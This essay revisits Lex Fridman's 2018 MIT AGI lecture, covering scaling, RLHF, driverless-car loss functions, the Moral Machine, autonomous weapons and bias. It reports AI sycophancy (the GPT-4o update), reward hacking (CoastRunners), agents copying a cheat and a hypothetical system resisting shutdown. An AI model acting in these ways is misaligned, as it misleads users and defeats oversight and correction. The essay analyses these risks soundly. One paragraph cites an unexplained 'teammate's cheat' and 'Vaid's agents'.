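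This is understandable, since Patel recalls that the transformer didn't become famous immediately, and Sutskever agrees. But Sutskever's talk, scheduled for ten days after the opening lecture, came much closer. When an audience member called the state of language generation "pretty abysmal" and asked what to do about it, Sutskever replied that "simply scaling up models that exist today" would go surprisingly far. He imagined a language model with a thousand layers and said the computing power for it would come soon.

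This remark carries limited weight because he made it in answer to a question, after a talk mostly about reinforcement learning. His boldest idea in the talk was that general intelligence might emerge from a society of agents competing with each other.

The talk also covered a way to give goals to agents, which Fridman expected would eventually be "dramatically smarter than us". People watch pairs of short clips and click on the better one. A program fits a reward function to their clicks, and reinforcement learning trains the agent to earn that reward. A simulated leg learned to do backflips from about 500 clicks. Paul Christiano and colleagues published the method in 2017. In their model, if clips A and B have total rewards R(A) and R(B), the probability that a person prefers A is e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)). With rewards of 2 and 1, the probability is about 73%. OpenAI later used the same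 approach to turn a language model into ChatGPT.

### The obstacles since 2018

Fridman listed several problems that deep learning still had to overcome, and they have fared very differently.

The need for **labelled data** has mostly stopped being a barrier. In pretraining, the long first stage of training a language model, developers can use almost any text they can get. But they still have to prepare some data. Sutskever told Patel he had heard that every company had teams building new tasks for reinforcement learning, and he suspected that they often modelled these on the tests they wanted their models to pass.

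**Transfer between domains.** Pretraining made models better at nearly everything at once, which is far more transfer than Fridman could point to in 2018. Sutskever still thought in 2025 that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but has a less impressive career than a talented student who practised for 100 hours. He also described a model that fixed one bug but introduced another, then brought the first one back. Coding agents have improved so much since then that this example is probably out of date.

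**Inefficient learning.** A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Evolution might explain that, because our ancestors needed good eyesight, but it can't easily explain why people also learn mathematics and coding from so few examples. Sutskever takes this as a sign that people have a better way of learning. Models also learn slowly from rewards. In the basic method, a model may take thousands of steps towards a solution before getting a single score for all of them. A value function, which estimates how well the attempt is going along the way, would let the model learn from a mistake sooner. Companies have mostly made up for inefficient learning by using more computing power.

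**Continual learning.** Fridman noted that engineers train a network and then apply it, while the brain is always learning. Sutskever called freezing a trained model "patently wrong" in 2018, and he was still arguing for continual learning in 2025. His 2018 talk also described a partial workaround, which is to put ten examples of a new task into the network's input and let it work out how to use them. People now do this with language models every day, but it leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

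**Edge cases.** Fridman worried about "the weird stuff that happens in the real world", especially around cars and robots. Larger and more varied training data cover more of it, but not all of it. Sutskever still found people's robustness "staggering" by comparison. Edge cases matter most where a single mistake can kill someone, so a high average score is weaker evidence of success here than for the other problems.

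### Did the paradigm shift?

Fridman thought existing methods would not reach human-level intelligence without "a major leap and breakthrough and paradigm shift". Whether such a shift has happened since depends on what counts as one.

The counterargument is that engineers already had nearly all the ingredients in January 2018, including backpropagation, the transformer, reinforcement learning and human feedback. They then added far more data and computing power, as Sutskever had recommended.

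Sutskever's later account gives more weight to the recipe. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, which began when people realised that pretraining improved predictably with size. Companies then added a lot of reinforcement learning, and by 2025 they may have been using more computing power for it than for pretraining. These changes altered how the whole field works, though they required few new components.

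Fridman underestimated what the methods he listed could do, and I think the stronger case is that progress so far has not required a paradigm shift. That doesn't mean the same methods will reach general intelligence. Sutskever, who had been right about scaling, told Patel that a hundred times more of it would not transform everything and that the field needed new ideas again. He also had a company to promote, which had $3 billion in funding and a different approach.

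Even so, forecast dates have moved closer. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless development was deliberately and substantially slowed. The group gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. It relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research. Sutskever, by contrast, had said in late 2025 that timelines might be long.

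Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029 in his 1999 and 2005 books and has kept to that date since, according to the publisher's note in his *The Singularity is Nearer*. That made him the optimist among Fridman's guests in 2018, but the AI Futures Project now expects much of what he predicted to arrive sooner.

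## How does the lecture turn ethics and safety into engineering problems?

The clearest example is EthicalCar, one of the three student projects. It builds on DeepTraffic, a simulated motorway from Fridman's self-driving course, where students used reinforcement learning to train a car to go as fast as possible. EthicalCar adds pedestrians, whom Fridman calls irrational and unpredictable, and includes human life in the loss function. In *MIT AGI*, Fridman tells the students that it is up to them to choose their car's goal, which the organisers had set in DeepTraffic.

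Suppose a student has trained three driving policies, with these invented results:

| Policy | Minutes per trip | Injuries per million trips |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 |
| B | 12 | 1 |
| C | 13 | 2 |

Nobody should choose C, because B is faster and hurts fewer people. A and B are both on the Pareto front, since A is faster and B is safer. To choose between them, the student could write the loss as minutes + w × injuries per million trips. Then A scores 10 + 4w and B scores 12 + w, and they tie at w = 2/3. Training favours A for smaller w and B for larger w.

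Switching from policy A to policy B adds two minutes to each of a million trips, or about 33,300 hours in total, and prevents three injuries. So a student who is indifferent between the two policies considers one injury as bad as about 11,100 extra hours of travel.

Fridman calls this trade-off a serious "engineering question" rather than an ethical one. He is right that engineers have to do a lot of the work. They can find A and B, rule out C, and perhaps invent a policy that beats all three. But how many hours of travel an injury is worth is a value judgement that no test of the car can settle, and Fridman leaves it to the students.

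The choice of formula is also a judgement. Suppose we add a policy D, which takes 11 minutes and injures three people per million trips. None of the others beats D on both time and injuries, so it belongs on the Pareto front too. But D never has the lowest loss, because A has a lower loss whenever w is below 1, and B has a lower loss whenever w is above 1/2. A student who instead asked for the fastest policy with at most three injuries per million trips would get D.

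The loss also adds up minutes and injuries regardless of whose they are. The passengers save time, while the pedestrians, who never agreed to the trade, suffer most of the injuries.

### Putting a price on a life

Fridman defends the exercise by pointing out that the US government and insurance companies already "put a price tag on human life". The US Department of Transportation, for example, set the value of a statistical life at $13.2 million for 2023. This figure is based on what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death, and isn't the price of any particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $132 to reduce their own risk by one in 100,000, they would together pay $13.2 million to prevent one expected death.

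The department values injuries as fractions of that amount, from 0.3% for a minor one to 4.7% for a moderate one and more for serious ones. The student's w can be checked against these values. At $20 an hour, roughly what the department uses for personal travel, 11,100 hours come to about $222,000. That is well above the roughly $40,000 for a minor injury and well below the roughly $620,000 for a moderate one. By the department's standards, the student should pick the faster car if the injuries are mostly bruises and the slower one if they are mostly broken bones.

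Anyone who releases policy A has accepted a w of 2/3 or less, even if they never wrote it down. Writing it down lets other people see the choice and argue with it, which I think is a good reply to the complaint that this approach is too cold. But it helps the public only if the number is published, as the department's figure is. A car company can keep its loss function private.

### The Moral Machine

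Fridman says that EthicalCar builds on the trolley problem, the thought experiment about diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and on the Moral Machine, an MIT Media Lab project. The Moral Machine updated the trolley problem for the designers of driverless cars, and Edmond Awad, who helped develop it, had spoken about it at an MIT seminar two months earlier (KSJ, 2017).

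Players of this online game decided whom a driverless car should hit when it could not avoid hitting someone. They gave 40 million answers, according to UrbanTurf's *MIT Applies the Trolley Problem to Driverless Cars*. The nine kinds of question included whether to save more people or fewer, passengers or pedestrians, women or men, the fit or the unfit, and people of high or low status. In the results, which Awad and colleagues published in *Nature* in October 2018, the strongest preferences were for saving people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

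A main criticism of the game is that it forced people to discriminate. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) also let people choose to treat both sides equally, and most did. So a player who saved the doctor over the homeless man may not have wanted cars to consider status.

EthicalCar avoids this problem because its loss function counts injuries regardless of who the victims are. It is also closer to real driving, where a car rarely has to choose a victim but constantly has to decide how fast to pass a parked van that might have a child behind it.

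### Angel, and the reward for being liked

Fridman presents Angel, short for "artificial neural generator of emotion and language", as a Turing test without words. Students train an LSTM to move the 26 muscles of a simple computer-generated face. An LSTM is a neural network that carries information from one moment to the next, so it can produce a smile that develops over time.

Each face has ten seconds to impress a viewer. Viewers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, compare two faces and keep the one they prefer, and the faces people love most win. Fridman and his teaching assistants also compete, using software that maps their expressions onto the same kind of face. This is a neat design because the humans can't win by being better-looking.

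The project draws on the work of Lisa Feldman Barrett, the psychologist among the guest speakers. Barrett argues in *How Emotions Are Made* (2017) that the brain constructs emotions such as anger and fear. The traditional view is that they are built in and that each has its own expression, which people everywhere recognise. According to Barrett, the brain constantly interprets rough signals from the body using concepts learned from other people, so a racing heart can become fear before an exam or excitement before a date. The face is a poor guide to which emotion a person feels. Barrett later said, based on a large review of the evidence, that people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry.

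Fridman concludes from this that people learn society's norms for expressing emotion, so a machine could learn them too. That is reasonable for expressions, but it doesn't follow that the machine would have emotions. In Barrett's account, emotions begin with a body that the brain has to keep alive, and Angel has only a face. Barrett's theory also suggests that Angel's task is rather odd. If viewers need context to tell what a face means, ten seconds of a face without a story will mostly reveal what they read into it.

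The competition also doesn't directly measure whether Angel makes anyone feel anything. It rewards a face for being liked, and a constant friendly smile could be enough for that.

A chatbot can do more harm this way than a face on a screen. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering people and encouraging their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been holding sycophancy in check. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company released the update because users in small trials had liked it.

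In the trials, much as in Angel's contest, people compared two versions and the more popular one won. The participants were right about what they liked, but OpenAI mistakenly treated their approval as a measure of whether the model was good for them.

DreamVision also used a popular vote, in which Mechanical Turk workers chose the most beautiful video combining ordinary footage with the dreamlike patterns of Google's DeepDream software. Fridman's team does not seem to have published results for any of the three competitions.

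### "Deeply flawed" loss functions

Later in the lecture, Fridman lists open problems for deep learning. One is that people define the loss and reward functions, which "therefore are deeply flawed". He is concerned with how systems behave outside the laboratory. An image classifier has a test set with correct answers, but a car on a real street does not, and its goal is to avoid killing pedestrians.

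The "therefore" isn't quite right. A loss function written by another machine could be just as bad, and so could a reward function that a program fitted to people's clicks, because any loss function stands in for something harder to state, and training lowers the loss even where the two differ. If EthicalCar's simulator recorded an injury only when the front of the car touched somebody, a car could reduce its loss by swerving so that pedestrians ran into its side.

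Designers can also leave something out. On 18 March 2018, eight weeks after the lecture, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software never classified her as a pedestrian because the designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The operator, who could have stopped the car, was looking at a phone.

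This strongly supports Fridman's general approach, because testing the car on EthicalCar's unpredictable pedestrians might have saved Herzberg, while the right view of the trolley problem wouldn't have.

A system can also exploit a gap in its objective that its designers never noticed. This is specification gaming, as in the cleaning robot example, and researchers also call it reward hacking. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a well-known case at OpenAI in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). They used reinforcement learning to train a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire and crashed into other boats, but it scored about 20% more on average than human players.

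Rejecting the teammate's cheat gave little protection. Repairing the reward alone may therefore not solve the problem, since the agents had apparently learned from the example even when it earned no reward. Fridman's projects each have one designer, one loss function and one agent. An engineer who tested each of Vaid's agents alone, as EthicalCar tests its cars, would have concluded that most were honest.

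### Weapons, and choices that nobody should optimise

Fridman presents autonomous weapons as the course's main topic in AI safety and leaves them to a separate talk by Richard Moyes of Article 36. He introduces the subject by saying there has been "a lot of agreement" about the hazards of systems that decide to kill a human being, though governments had agreed on much less.

Moyes explained his position to a House of Lords committee in June 2023 (Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He defines an autonomous weapon as one that a commander activates in an area, and whose sensors then determine exactly when and where it applies force by detecting something that matches a stored target profile. Many missile defence systems already work this way. Moyes doesn't want to ban those, because they scan a patch of sky for a known radar signature and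 their users can predict what they will do.

He worries more about loitering munitions such as the HAROP, which can fly over an area for a long time looking for a target. If one system watches 10 square kilometres for ten minutes and another watches 100 square kilometres for six hours, the second covers ten times the area for 36 times as long, so its user has to anticipate 360 times as much.

Moyes's test is "meaningful human control", a phrase that Article 36 had promoted since 2013. In *Meaningful human control, artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) broke it down into four requirements: the technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent; the user must have accurate information; a human must exercise timely judgement and be able to intervene; and there must be accountability. Engineers can design for most of these requirements. Moyes told the committee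 that a weapon would fail the test if it kept learning new target profiles after its release, or if nobody could limit how long and how widely it operated.

Moyes also wants to ban every autonomous weapon that targets people, however well it works. When a committee member suggested that AI might make a landmine smarter and safer, he replied that the countries that negotiated the mine ban had heard that kind of argument and rejected it. He considers it dehumanising for a machine to process people for death. He also doubts that a sensor could tell soldiers from civilians, because whether someone is a legitimate target under the law depends on the context, and even carrying a gun isn't enough to make them one.

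Moyes's ban on autonomous weapons shows a limit of treating ethics as engineering, because it removes an option whatever its score, while EthicalCar's loss function lets enough saved time outweigh harm. A supporter of these weapons could argue that a machine might make fewer mistakes than a frightened soldier. If so, the ban would lead to more deaths. Moyes accepts that there is a military case for such weapons, but he thinks the risk to society is greater.

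Autonomous weapons also fit badly with Fridman's wish to find out how far away AGI is before considering its effects. Moyes said sentry guns on the Korean border could already target people autonomously, though nobody was using them that way, and he wanted a ban before anyone did. None of this depends on human-level intelligence, and landmines work without any intelligence.

Governments have moved slowly. They began talks at the UN in Geneva in 2014, and a formal group of experts first met in November 2017, two months before the lecture. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules. In 2023, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who gave evidence alongside Moyes, told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that the campaign against such weapons had been going on at the UN for ten years, and called it "very depressing".

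### Bias

Fridman promises a speaker on bias for later in 2018. He wants AI systems that operate under social norms but reason "beyond the flawed aspects" of those norms, though he doesn't explain who would decide which aspects are flawed. Angel would learn the norms of whichever Mechanical Turk workers took part.

Bias has the same structure as EthicalCar. Suppose a bank's software looks for borrowers who will default, in two groups of 100 people. In the first group 50 will default, and in the second 20 will. The software flags 50 people in the first group, 40 of them correctly, and 20 in the second, 16 of them correctly. It wrongly flags 10 of the 50 reliable borrowers in the first group (20%), but only 4 of the 80 in the second (5%). Yet it seems fair by two other measures, because in both groups 80% of its flags are correct and it catches 80% of the defaulters.

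Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that better programming can't remove this conflict. If the groups have different default rates and the predictions are imperfect, flags that are equally reliable in both groups must have unequal error rates, so somebody has to choose which kind of equality matters more.

### The danger the lecture only names

Fridman sets aside the idea of a robot takeover in his opening minutes and never returns to it, though he talks at length about building systems of human-level intelligence.

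EthicalCar doesn't capture this problem because it assumes that people stay in control. If the car hits too many pedestrians, the student notices, raises w and retrains it. A system more capable than its designers might not allow that correction. Under the loss function above, a trip that never ends takes unlimited minutes, so being switched off halfway would be about the worst outcome for the car. The simulated car can't prevent this, but a system that could plan far ahead and understood its own situation might try to, even though nobody had given it the goal of surviving.

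Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says that before people could lose control of AI, it would have to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. It cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, published in February, which judged that the systems of the time could not cause such a loss of control. In September, Axios added that some AI agents had recently acted autonomously and maliciously.

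### What Fridman has said since

Fridman has given the danger more attention on his podcast than he did in the course. In June 2024 he interviewed Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks controlling superintelligence is as impossible as perpetual motion. In the podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Fridman says he is excited about the future and believes it will be good, partly because of technology. But he says people must not build technology "with blinders on", ignoring the risks, including existential ones. He first asks Yampolskiy how likely superintelligent AI is to destroy human civilisation, and when Yampolskiy asks for a timeframe, Fridman suggests a hundred years.

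That is close to the question he had set aside in 2018. The guest may partly explain the change, since anyone interviewing Yampolskiy would ask about doom. When Fridman surveyed the field with two machine learning researchers in January 2026, he introduced the conversation by mentioning "exciting technical breakthroughs" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for State of AI in 2026*).
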